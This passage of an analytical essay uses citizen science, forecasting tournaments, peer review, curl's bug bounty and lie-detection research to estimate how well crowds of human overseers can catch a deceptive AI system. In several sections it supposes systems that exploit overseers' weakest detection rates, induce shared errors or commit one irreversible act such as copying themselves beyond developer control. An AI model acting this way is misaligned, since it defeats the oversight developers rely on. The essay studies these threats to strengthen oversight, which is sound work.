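Most of the candidates the software missed seemed to have either irregular timing, because they orbited double stars or neighbours pulled on them, or orbits so long that Kepler may have seen fewer than three dips. The volunteers were useful mainly because they could notice a single dip, while the software looked for dips that repeated regularly. *Planet Hunters. V* (2013) concludes that algorithms are better at finding small planets, whose dips tend to get lost in the noise when people search by eye.

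Planet Hunters also shows how to keep a lone discoverer from being outvoted. The team pooled the volunteers' markings to produce candidates, but it also ran a forum where anyone could draw attention to a strange star and examine all its data. Experts then checked the promising ones, so a single sharp-eyed volunteer was enough. The project's successor, described in *Planet Hunters TESS II* (2020), has volunteers search a newer telescope's data for events that the main software missed or was designed to ignore.

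### Foldit, Quantum Moves and the value of a score

Foldit is a computer game in which players fold a protein, a chain of small molecules, into its natural shape. Natural shapes tend to have low energy, so the program scores each shape by its estimated energy. Players therefore know after every move whether they are doing better.

In 2011, players of the protein-folding game Foldit helped determine the structure of an enzyme from a virus that causes an AIDS-like disease in monkeys. Biologists had grown crystals of the enzyme and recorded how the crystals scattered X-rays, but the scattering pattern alone doesn't give the enzyme's shape. Researchers normally start with an approximate model and use a computer to test whether that model, placed in the crystal, could have produced the pattern. Gilski, Kazmierczyk and colleagues (2011), in *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded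 as a monomer*, report that every available program and existing model had failed. Foldit players then produced more than a million models, and one of them worked.

This is a clear case of picking the best of many attempts rather than pooling them. An average of a million shapes would have been useless, and the other players' failures did no harm. Nobody had to trust the winning players, because the researchers tested the finished structure against the 5% of X-ray measurements they had set aside while refining it, and it predicted them well. *Crystal structure of a monomeric retroviral protease* (Khatib, DiMaio and the Foldit Contenders Group, 2011) lists the players among its authors.

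Later Foldit results suggest that the players depend on good feedback. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* describes two puzzles on the same protein. Players could not get near the true structure when they started with only computer-generated models, but they reached it when they had a blurred three-dimensional map from an electron microscope. With such data, players can beat specialists. In a contest described in *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework*, a team of Foldit players competed against trained crystallographers, undergraduates and algorithms, and built the most accurate structure once the organisers had excluded the protein's disordered parts. A person searching an AI system for a secret trigger has no comparable map, and often no score that rises as the search gets closer.

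People can use scores to identify the best player and still misjudge what the crowd achieved. In Quantum Moves, a game made by physicists in Denmark, players moved a simulated atom as quickly as possible without disturbing its quantum state. In a 2016 *Nature* paper, *Exploring the quantum speed limit with computer games*, Sørensen and colleagues reported that players had succeeded where standard computer optimisation failed. Two years later, the physicist Dries Sels showed that a simple algorithm, which started from a random attempt and improved it in small steps, outperformed the players. The computer scientist Allan Grønlund confirmed this in 2019, and Sørensen and colleagues retracted their paper in 2020.

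The players' solutions were real, but the comparison was flawed because the available algorithms had been used poorly. To show that a crowd of overseers adds something, researchers should compare it with the best automated search that the same money could buy.

### A small share of volunteers does most of the work

Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, analysed seven projects on Zooniverse, the platform that hosts Planet Hunters and Galaxy Zoo. About 100,000 people took part in the projects' first six months. Most came once and did very little, while the most active tenth made almost 80% of the contributions, mainly by spending more time. They also worked faster, but they gained that speed over several sessions, which suggests practice more than talent.

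Counting participants can therefore lead us to overestimate how much searching they did. If 1,000 people register to examine an AI model and follow the same pattern, 100 of them will do four fifths of the work. The other 900 could still help if the task needs only one lucky idea, but they would contribute little to a search that requires weeks of study.

AI has since taken over much of the routine sorting. In March 2025 the European Space Agency released a catalogue of more than 380,000 galaxies from its Euclid telescope. The AI model Zoobot had classified them after learning from the answers of almost 10,000 volunteers. AI models also searched the images for gravitational lenses, rare cases in which one galaxy bends the light of another. Volunteers then inspected the most promising images, and experts selected about 500 final candidates.

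This arrangement saves volunteers a lot of time, but they cannot recover a lens that the AI has discarded. An AI developer that lets a model choose which transcripts human overseers read would face the same problem, and it would be more worrying if that model were deceptive. Giving some overseers a random sample of all the transcripts would reduce the problem.

The same has happened in protein folding. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts many protein structures directly from the proteins' chemical sequences, so biologists seldom need a million human attempts. People can still correct errors from experiments and software. In 2025, *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers* reported that Foldit players had improved existing structures based on X-ray data.

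### The Good Judgment Project

Forecasts can be scored only once the outcomes are known. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, which funds research for the United States intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to find better ways of predicting world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner describe the project in *Superforecasting* (2015).

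The tournament had nearly 500 questions, each with a deadline, on topics such as elections, wars and economies. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities and could revise them as news came in. The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them about an hour's training in probability. The training alone improved accuracy by roughly 10%.

The project used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast for each possible outcome and what happened. Suppose someone gives an event an 80% chance, and therefore a 20% chance of not happening. If it happens, the score is

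(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.08.

If an event given an 80% chance doesn't happen, the forecaster's score is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.5. The rule rewards honesty because a person who believes the chance is 80% expects a score of 0.32 by reporting 80% and 0.365 by exaggerating to 95%.

After the first year, the researchers took the top 2% of about 2,800 forecasters, named them superforecasters and put them in teams together. Their average score that year was 0.25, against 0.37 for everyone else (lower is better). That gap is weak evidence of skill, because they were chosen for their scores and some had surely been lucky. The gap widened in later years, which is stronger evidence, and over the whole tournament the superforecasters did more than 60% better than the others.

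About 70% of superforecasters in one year were still in the top 2% the next, and the correlation between people's results in successive years was about 0.65. If scores followed a normal curve, the top 2% would average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.65, regression to the mean should have brought that average down to about 1.6 the following year, which is still better than 94% of people. The superforecasters did better than this, but they had also received capable teammates and a flattering title. The experiment shows that the combination worked, but it doesn't show how much of the result came from picking the right people.

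An organisation could select overseers in the same way, but it would need to know which of their judgments were correct. A forecaster who predicts that a government will survive the year learns the answer by the end of it, but an overseer who clears a deceptive system may never learn of the mistake, and their record would not show it. The organisation would therefore have to score overseers on deceptions it had planted, as was done with the imaginary planets. Those scores will be a good guide to how well overseers catch real deceptions only if the real ones resemble the planted ones.

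### Averaging and extremizing

An average is always at least as accurate as its members are on average, when accuracy means squared error. If *pᵢ* is each person's forecast, *p̄* the average forecast, and *o* the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if not), then

(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The last term measures how much the forecasters disagree. Suppose three people give an event chances of 90%, 60% and 30%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. Subtracting the variance of their forecasts, 0.06, gives 0.16, the squared error of the average forecast. This is lower than the forecasters' average error but much higher than the best forecaster's, and nobody could have identified the best forecaster beforehand from a single question.

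Averages of probabilities also tend to be too cautious. If ten people each have a different piece of evidence pointing to the same conclusion, each might say 70%, though anyone who had all ten pieces would be much more confident. The Good Judgment Project corrected for this by extremizing, which means pushing the average away from 50%. One way is to square the odds:

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²),

which turns 70% into about 84%.

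Under the Brier score, this change helps if events with an average forecast of 70% happen more than about 77% of the time, and hurts otherwise. When forecasters have all read the same news, their average already contains most of what they know, so extremizing makes it overconfident. Extremizing also enlarges any mistake they all share.

The method worked very well in the tournament. Tetlock and Gardner report that in the second year only one of the 2,800 volunteers, a retired programmer called Doug Lorch, beat the extremizing algorithm. The algorithm also gave more weight to forecasters with good records, so it did not simply average an ordinary crowd. Lorch's own record was some evidence of his ability, since he had finished fifth the year before.

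Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, separated the effects of these factors more carefully. They randomly assigned more than 2,400 participants either to state probabilities or to trade in a prediction market, where people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Over 261 questions, market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the stated probabilities. But when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records, then extremized the result (moved it closer to 0% or 100%), the teams' stated probabilities were more accurate than the market prices. How an organisation combines its overseers' judgments can therefore matter as much as the number of overseers.

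### Small crowds chosen by record

Averaging a few people with good records is a middle option between trusting the single best judge and averaging everyone. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds*, ranked judges by a sign of ability, such as their accuracy on several recent questions, and averaged the estimates of the top five. They tested this in simulations and on 90 existing data sets. The best single judge and the full average each did well in some settings and poorly in others, while a select crowd of about five was accurate in nearly all of them.

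A group of five top-ranked judges cancels much of the individual error and leaves out people who mostly add noise. It also limits the effect of a mistake in the ranking, since a judge who ranked highly by luck gets only a fifth of the weight. The gains from adding more judges shrink quickly if their errors overlap, as we saw with the effective number of judges.

Forecasting by AI systems now provides a larger test of the same idea. In spring 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament in which 173 automated forecasters, or bots, answered 297 questions. A team of ten professional human forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus ranked the bots on the questions the professionals did not answer, then tested teams of bots of different sizes on the other 99, so it did not choose the bots with hindsight.

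Scores are relative to the human team, with zero meaning equal accuracy. The top bot alone scored −4.51 points per question. Teams of two to ten bots, which mostly used the median forecast, scored around −2. Scores declined as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about fifty. The differences among the small teams are too noisy to show that any one size is best.

In the next tournament, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The top ten were almost level with the professionals, but pooling every bot would have made AI look far behind them.

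The advice to rely on a small, select crowd does not hold for a search whose results can be checked. Adding a weak bot makes a median forecast worse, but if a weak searcher finds a real trigger, the finding is valid whatever the searcher's record. An organisation might therefore let everyone search and keep the select crowd for judging reports that nobody can reproduce.

### When people see each other's answers

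Averaging helps because people disagree, and people who see one another's answers tend to disagree less. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Switzerland factual questions on topics such as geography and crime. Each student estimated each answer five times. Between rounds, some saw none of the others' estimates, some saw the average, and some saw every estimate.

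Students who saw other people's answers moved their own towards them. The estimates became more alike, but the group's collective error did not shrink. The students also grew more confident, and the true answer more often fell at the edge of the group's range or outside it.

The three forecasters from the earlier example show how this can happen. Suppose they talk, and their forecasts of 90%, 60% and 30% move to 65%, 60% and 55%. The average is still 60%, so the group is no more accurate. But the average individual error has fallen from 0.22 to 0.16, so the forecasters look better on average, and people are likely to trust their forecasts more because they are similar. The group has also lost its one excellent forecast, which matters most in a search for hidden deception, where the dissenting opinion may be the only correct one.

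In the Good Judgment Project, however, teams that discussed their forecasts were about 10% more accurate than the pooled forecasts of people working alone. The difference is probably that the forecasters could share news, arguments and sources, and had months to learn who was usually right. The Swiss students saw only numbers, which gave them a reason to conform but nothing to learn from. Overseers could get some of the benefits of both independent work and discussion by writing down their own findings before discussing the evidence.

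### Forecasts of AI progress

Even a large, varied and experienced crowd can err in one direction. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it slightly.

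Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most, but several were still too low. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, some of the most famous in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

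These misses are related. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, and many forecasts assumed something between the old trend and the new one. A forecaster who underestimated the pace of progress would be too low on mathematics, programming and revenue. So the record may show one large shared error several times, and it is weak evidence that superforecasters are bad at forecasting in general. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have little visible effect on employment and economic output by now.

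Still, averaging the forecasts did not protect against the errors, because nearly all of them were in the same direction. Choosing forecasters by their track record did not help either. The superforecasters had earned their reputation mainly on geopolitics, where assuming slow change is often wise, and that habit may have hurt them here.

Some people in the crowd did have better answers. Todd calculates that someone would have done well by expecting what company leaders predicted for the next six months to happen in six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, also came fairly close, with events moving 70% to 90% as fast as it described. But nobody could check these predictions at the time, and people had good reason to discount executives who profit from excitement about AI. An overseer who alone suspects a system and has no proof is in much the same position as these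 forecasters.

### AI systems against the best human forecasters

*ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of questions about future events, found that expert human forecasters outperformed the best language model. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had projected that this would happen around November, with a range of nearly two years.

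The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also accepts that its adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

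Questions taken from prediction platforms pose a further difficulty because AI systems can see the current market price and do well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested whether any of ForecastBench's 527 forecasters had beaten the price. Of those with enough finished questions to judge, 442 had done worse and none had demonstrably done better. Only a Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came close. On these questions, the market price, a pooled judgment that anyone could look up, was at least as good as the best individual systems.

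Metaculus avoids both problems by giving professionals and bots the same questions at the same time and hiding the professionals' forecasts from the bots. The gap has almost closed, with the ten-bot team scoring −20.03 against the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 that summer. Wilson finds the latest difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, four of the ten professionals still ranked above every bot.

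Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported in September that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time. AI's progress surprised some specialists. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but by August considered them close (*Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judges that AI now equals or beats top humans on traditional questions, and asks how well it will do on less familiar kinds, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

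A company could therefore use AI forecasters alongside people to estimate how likely a system is to misbehave. But if the AI forecasters share an underlying model with the system, they may make the same errors as the system in the cases that matter most.

### Galaxies and elections do not hide

In both fields, the thing people are trying to find does not change in response to their weaknesses. The size of a planet does not depend on how well volunteers can see small ones, so Schwamb and colleagues could measure a success rate with artificial planets and apply it to real ones. Overseers who catch 85% of one kind of deception and 10% of another will catch just under half overall if the two are equally common. But a deceptive system that knows these rates will use the second kind every time, and the overseers' success rate will fall to 10% even though their skill is unchanged.

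Pooling has the same weakness, because it works when people's mistakes scatter around the truth, as they do for most pictures of galaxies. Nearly all forecasters erred in the same direction about AI, even though the events they were predicting weren't designed to mislead them. A deceptive system can try to cause this kind of shared error by giving every overseer the same convincing reason to believe that nothing is wrong.

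## How many detections are needed, and which alarms can be believed

A system may still get away with a deception that one overseer detects. One detection may not be enough to prevent the harm, or nobody may believe the overseer who made it.

### One catch or every catch

Suppose that a system commits *m* deceptive acts and the overseers, as a group, have an independent chance *q* of catching each one. If they need to catch only one, they succeed with probability

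1 − (1 − q)^m.

With q = 0.05 and m = 50, this is about 92%. If they need to catch every act, they succeed with probability

q^m,

which is only about 0.5% for 50 acts even when q = 0.9. Overseers who miss 19 acts out of 20 can therefore be fairly reliable at finding out that a system deceives, while overseers who catch nine out of ten will almost never prevent every deception.

The number of searchers needed differs just as much between catching one act and catching all of them. If each searcher has a 10% chance of catching any given act, one searcher who checks all 50 acts has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one. An organisation would need 81 such searchers, each checking every act, to have a 99% chance of catching all 50.

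The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished these situations in a 1983 paper on how groups provide things that benefit all their members. In a best-shot case, the group does as well as its most successful member. His example was a ring of missile batteries around a city that all fire at one incoming missile, so a single hit saves everyone. In a weakest-link case, the group does only as well as its least successful member. His example was a low-lying island where each resident builds a stretch of the sea wall and the water comes in over the lowest stretch.

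People's incentives to make an effort also differ between the two cases. A battery crew that expects another crew to hit the missile can save its ammunition, but no islander can make up for a neighbour's low wall. If an organisation worries that its searchers will leave the work to one another, it might get more effort by giving each person a part of the system that nobody else checks. But a deception hidden in one part would then have to get past only one person.

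A study of peer reviewers shows how much the two demands can differ. In 2008 Schroter and colleagues took three papers reporting medical trials, added nine major errors to each, and sent them to about 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper. On average, they found between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper.

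A reviewer who finds an average of 2.58 errors out of nine has about a 29% chance of finding each one. If those chances were equal and independent, the reviewer would find at least one error 95% of the time but all nine only once in about 76,000 attempts. Three such reviewers together would find all nine less than 2% of the time. An editor who will reject a paper for one serious error can therefore rely on reviewers much more than an editor who wants to publish a fully corrected version.

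The reviewers' scores were more spread out than this calculation assumes. Their standard deviation was 1.9 errors on the paper with the lowest average, compared with the 1.4 expected if every reviewer had the same chance of finding each error. This implies that individual detection rates varied by roughly 16 percentage points on either side of the average, because some reviewers were more skilled or read more carefully. If so, perhaps one reviewer in seven would find no major errors, and the best reviewers would find far more than three.

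Making every reviewer better has proved difficult. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training had no measurable effect on the quality of their reports, though results varied widely between trials. A checklist seems more promising. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained junior reviewers who used one were better than journals' usual process at spotting poorly reported trials. But a checklist mainly helps with faults that somebody has thought to list, and a deceptive system would have good reason to choose a fault that isn't on it.

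### Persistent deception and a single irreversible act

A system that slants its advice in every conversation gives overseers many chances to catch it. If the developer will withdraw the system as soon as anyone proves one deception, the overseers are in the best-shot case, and even a low catch rate can be enough.

The 92% figure assumes that the overseers have an independent chance of catching each act. A system that repeats one trick may stay in the same blind spot every time, in which case fifty acts give the overseers no better chance of catching it than one.

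The overseers' chances are much worse if a system behaves well until it commits one irreversible act, such as copying itself to computers outside the developer's control. Then *m* is 1, and the overseers' chance of success is *q*, or 5% in the example. If the system makes many attempts at such an act, the overseers must catch every one, which is the weakest-link case.

A catch must also come in time, and someone must act on it. A system might deceive people once a week and do something irreversible in week 50. If the developer takes 20 weeks to investigate an alarm and respond, only catches in the first 30 weeks can help, and the chance of stopping the system falls from 92% to 79%. If the developer also dismisses half of the correct alarms, the chance falls to 53%. A faster response can therefore help as much as adding many searchers.

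### When several searchers must agree

A developer may be unwilling to withdraw an expensive system because one person objects. If it waits until *k* searchers raise the alarm, the *k*th-best searcher has to clear the bar. When an average of λ searchers clear it, the chance that at least *k* do is approximately

1 − e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(k−1)/(k−1)!).

An even chance of at least one success requires λ = 0.69, as before. An even chance of at least two requires λ = 1.68, and an even chance of at least ten requires λ = 9.67. For a given bar, a quorum of ten therefore takes about 14 times as many searchers as a quorum of one, whatever the shape of the tail.

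If the crowd cannot grow, the shape of the tail does matter. With an exponential tail, the *k*th-best performance is roughly ln *k* units below the best. With a power-law tail, it is roughly the best divided by k^(1/α), a much larger drop. The table shows the highest bar that 1,000 independent searchers have an even chance of clearing, using the same normal and heavy-tailed curves as the earlier comparison of crowd sizes.

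| Searchers who must clear the bar | Normal curve | Heavy tail (α = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

A heavy-tailed distribution of skill helps a crowd of overseers because it gives the crowd one or two exceptional people. Requiring ten people to agree loses most of that advantage, because the exceptional people's detections then count only if eight or nine others agree.

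### How much one alarm proves

This loss is worth accepting because a large crowd raises many false alarms even when its members are careful. Suppose that 1 system in 100 is deceptive and that 1,000 independent searchers examine each system. Each searcher has a 5% chance of detecting a deceptive system and a 0.1% chance of wrongly accusing an honest one.

At least one person will almost certainly raise the alarm about a deceptive system. But the chance that at least one person accuses an honest system is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If all we know is that somebody has raised an alarm, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the system is deceptive as

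0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.63) ≈ 1.6%.

The chance that the system was deceptive was already 1% before the search, so the alarm adds very little information. For an alarm to mean an even chance of deception, each searcher could wrongly accuse only about one honest system in 100,000.

Requiring a quorum of ten alarms fixes this. On average, a deceptive system triggers 50 correct alarms and an honest one triggers one false alarm. An honest system reaches ten only about once in nine million cases, so any system that reaches the quorum is almost certainly deceptive.

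Now suppose that only two people in the crowd can see the deception, perhaps because only they know the field in which the system gives slanted advice. Even if both always report it, no quorum will reliably catch the system without also flagging many honest ones. The alarm count would reach a quorum of ten only if at least eight other people raised false alarms about the same system, which happens about once in 100,000 cases. A quorum of two would catch the system, but 26% of honest systems would also reach it, so a flagged system would have only a 3.7% chance of being deceptive. A quorum of five would raise that chance to about 18% but miss the deceptive system more than nine times in ten.

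Alarms are also less reliable when searchers make the same mistakes. If 1% of honest systems have a harmless quirk that looks suspicious to 5% of searchers, those systems trigger as many alarms as the deceptive ones, and a system that reaches the quorum of ten has only about an even chance of being deceptive. The AI judges with correlated errors would be prone to such shared mistakes.

Checkable evidence works better than counting heads. Suppose each searcher who raises an alarm must supply an input that triggers the hidden behaviour, and that a test of these inputs wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000. Only about 0.1% of honest systems will then have a confirmed alarm against them. If one of the two experts supplies an input that works, the chance that the system is deceptive is

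0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 91%.

It makes no difference if the other 998 people saw nothing, but somebody has to test the alarms. For every 100 systems, the crowd will raise about 102 alarms, of which two are correct. An organisation that has time to test only ten, chosen at random, has a 19% chance of testing a correct one.

### Too many reports to check

The volunteers who maintain curl, a free program for transferring data, have had to deal with both false bug reports and too many correct ones. In *The pressure*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. Between April 2019 and January 2026, curl's bug bounty uncovered 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid over $100,000.

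Most reports to curl's bug bounty were wrong even before AI made the problem worse, and 65.3% did not describe a bug of any kind (Stenberg, *curl bug-bounty stats*, October 2024). The share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had been above 15% in earlier years, but it fell below 5% in 2025 as people submitted plausible nonsense from language models. The maintainers then had to investigate more than twenty reports for each real vulnerability, up from six or seven.

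The curl maintainers tried to filter out reports that no human had researched. According to the Linux news site LWN, a form asking people to declare whether they had used AI worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. People the project banned could open a new account the next day. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports to remove the incentive to make them up. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would return to the HackerOne platform in March, still without rewards.

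Curl's sharp rise in reports was unusual. HackerOne's figures showed that reports to comparable open-source projects, such as Ruby and Node, had stayed flat or fallen slightly. Bug bounties in general kept growing. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, said that payouts to researchers rose 26% year on year in the first half of 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*).

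Stenberg wrote in the autumn that the false reports had been "practically gone" since the spring, and that AI-assisted reports often included a working demonstration of the problem. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts, puts the confirmed share back at 15% to 16%. But by then curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and each took time to verify, fix and explain to users.

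Stenberg wrote that he was working longer hours than ever and was worried about the rest of the team. According to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*, the project announced it would accept no vulnerability reports that month. From 26 October it asked people to report less serious flaws in public, where others could help assess them, even though attackers could read the reports too. Demonstrations had made the reports much easier to believe, but the maintainers still lacked the time to deal with them. An AI developer in the same position might leave a correct alarm unread for weeks.

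In November, Anthropic's automated scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of the claims identified real problems, but the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities and classed the other 36 as ordinary bugs. Of the remaining four claims, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that the suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The maintainers had recently raised their standard for what counts as a vulnerability, which partly explains why they accepted so few.

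The same scanner had earlier helped an Anthropic employee find one of curl's worst flaws in years, which could let a malicious server run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. Stenberg thought a successful attack would be very difficult but praised the report, which came with everything needed to reproduce the flaw. If maintainers had begun to ignore the scanner because most of its reports were trivial, they could have missed this one.

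With reports of AI deception, it would be just as hard to tell what a successful test has confirmed. If a searcher finds an input that makes a model state something false, and everyone who tries it gets the same result, that confirms that the model makes the false statement. It doesn't prove deception, because the model may be wrong about the subject. People can also misread their own results, as in the trading firm Jane Street's contest to find hidden behaviour in AI models, where some claims of success were mistaken.

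The largest public record of a backlog concerns flaws found by Anthropic's models. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which stood as follows on 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to software maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
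| Fixed | 629 |

The firms had reviewed one finding in six, and 94% of those they reviewed were real. Maintainers had fixed one reported flaw in eight, though many fixes will arrive later. Anthropic says that human review is the step that limits the pace, and that many confirmed flaws have yet to be reported. It sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without outside review.

The 94% includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The firms also reviewed the findings that seemed most serious first, so the share may differ among the rest. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's published figures around the end of August and found that the summary counted 421 fixed flaws but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that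 sells vulnerability data.

Garrity also compared severity ratings for findings that both Anthropic's model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. With a backlog this long, people use the ratings to decide what to look at first, and a model that rates nine in ten findings high or critical gives them little help.

The queue has been growing much faster than people can clear it. Between Garrity's count and early November, the number of possible vulnerabilities rose by nearly 12,000 and the number of fixes by about 200. More searchers, human or artificial, would find more possible vulnerabilities, but the shortage is of people who can do the later stages of work in the table.

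### Lie detection, where there is often nothing to reproduce

Overseers may have to judge from a system's statements alone whether it is telling the truth. Psychologists have tested people on a similar task for decades, usually by showing them videos of strangers who are lying or telling the truth.

In *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), Bond and DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. People without special aids or training were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, so they mistook 39% of truths for lies.

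In theory, a crowd could turn even this small difference into near certainty. Marshall and colleagues' result about quorums applies here, with the required share of votes anywhere between 39% and 47%. A thousand independent judges who called a statement a lie whenever at least 43% of them thought so would be right more than 99% of the time. (A simple majority vote would catch only about 3% of lies, because more than half of the judges usually believe the liar.)

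Real judges are not independent in this way. In 2008, Bond and DePaulo analysed 247 samples of judges and found that judges' verdicts depended more on how credible the speaker seemed than on anything else. Some people look honest whether they are lying or not, and most judges believe them. A thousand judges watching a very convincing liar will mostly make the same mistake, and no fixed quorum can correct for it.

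Picking the best judges does not help much either. In the same analysis, after Bond and DePaulo allowed for luck, judges' ability to detect lies had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. The best of 1,000 people would be expected to be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and so to detect about 50% of lies instead of 47%. An organiser would gain far more by selecting among the peer reviewers, whose detection rates seemed to vary by about 16 points.

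The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman argued that some people are much better than average at detecting lies. They tested police officers, lawyers, therapists and others, and identified a few whom they called "wizards". By 2004 O'Sullivan had counted 31 among more than 13,000 people tested, according to Payne, in *TEST OF TRUTH If sleeping dogs lie, wizards will spot it*. Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied in 2007 that chance could explain the high scores. O'Sullivan answered that they had misrepresented how she and Ekman selected people.

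The number of people who pass by luck depends heavily on the selection procedure. Suppose 13,000 people, each with a 54% chance of judging any video correctly, take a ten-video test. About 260 of them will get at least nine right by luck. If those 260 take two more ten-video tests and need at least eight right on at least one of them, about 44 will pass. If they need at least eight right on both, only about two will. Finding 31 wizards would therefore be unremarkable under the easier rule but good evidence of talent under the harder one.

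Testing the same people again is a better way to separate skill from luck. In *Deception Detection Expertise* (2008), Gary Bond (not the Bond of the other studies) showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons. Two correctional officers stood out, with over 80% accuracy in the first of two assessments. A few people may be very good at judging some kinds of liar, though skill at judging felons may not carry over to language models.

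Most people may be poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few reliable ones. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) examined both explanations and found that people strongly associate lying with seeming incompetent. That habit would be a serious handicap against a system more capable than its judges. If there are few reliable signs, even judges without this habit have little evidence to use, and adding more judges does not create any.

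Discussion may help people use the evidence they have. In 2015 Klein and Epley reported four experiments in which people watched ten video clips and judged them either alone or after talking in groups of three. Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport* reports that the groups detected up to 62% of lies, while the best average for individuals was 54%. In a summary quoted by Bownds (2015) in *Groups are better lie detectors than individuals*, Klein and Epley attribute the gain to the discussion itself, not to combining separate opinions. The groups were no better than individuals at recognising truths.

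Other studies are less encouraging. In *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals*, Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues list two that found no advantage for groups, although one of those used only two speakers. In their own experiment, 250 people judged 16 written accounts of holidays, half of them invented. Most then saw the verdicts and reasons of one to 13 others and could change their minds. Average accuracy rose only from 64.6% to 66.6%, and seeing more opinions made no significant difference. The gain was not clearly larger than in a control group that saw no opinions, so part of it may have come from having a second chance to think.

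Participants could have made better use of the advice they received. On average, 70% of the verdicts they saw were correct. If the advisers' errors were independent, someone who always followed the majority of the 13 advisers would be right about 94% of the time. Participants fell short of that either because the advisers tended to be wrong about the same stories or because participants gave too much weight to their own first impressions.

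As in the forecasting teams, talking seems most likely to help when people have facts and arguments to exchange. *Thinking together* found that a brief group discussion improved people's recognition of fake news more than extra time to think alone did. Someone in the group may know that a claim in a news story is false, but usually nobody has anything to check a stranger's account of a holiday against. Scientific American similarly reports that people are generally poor at detecting lies unless they have information that contradicts the story.

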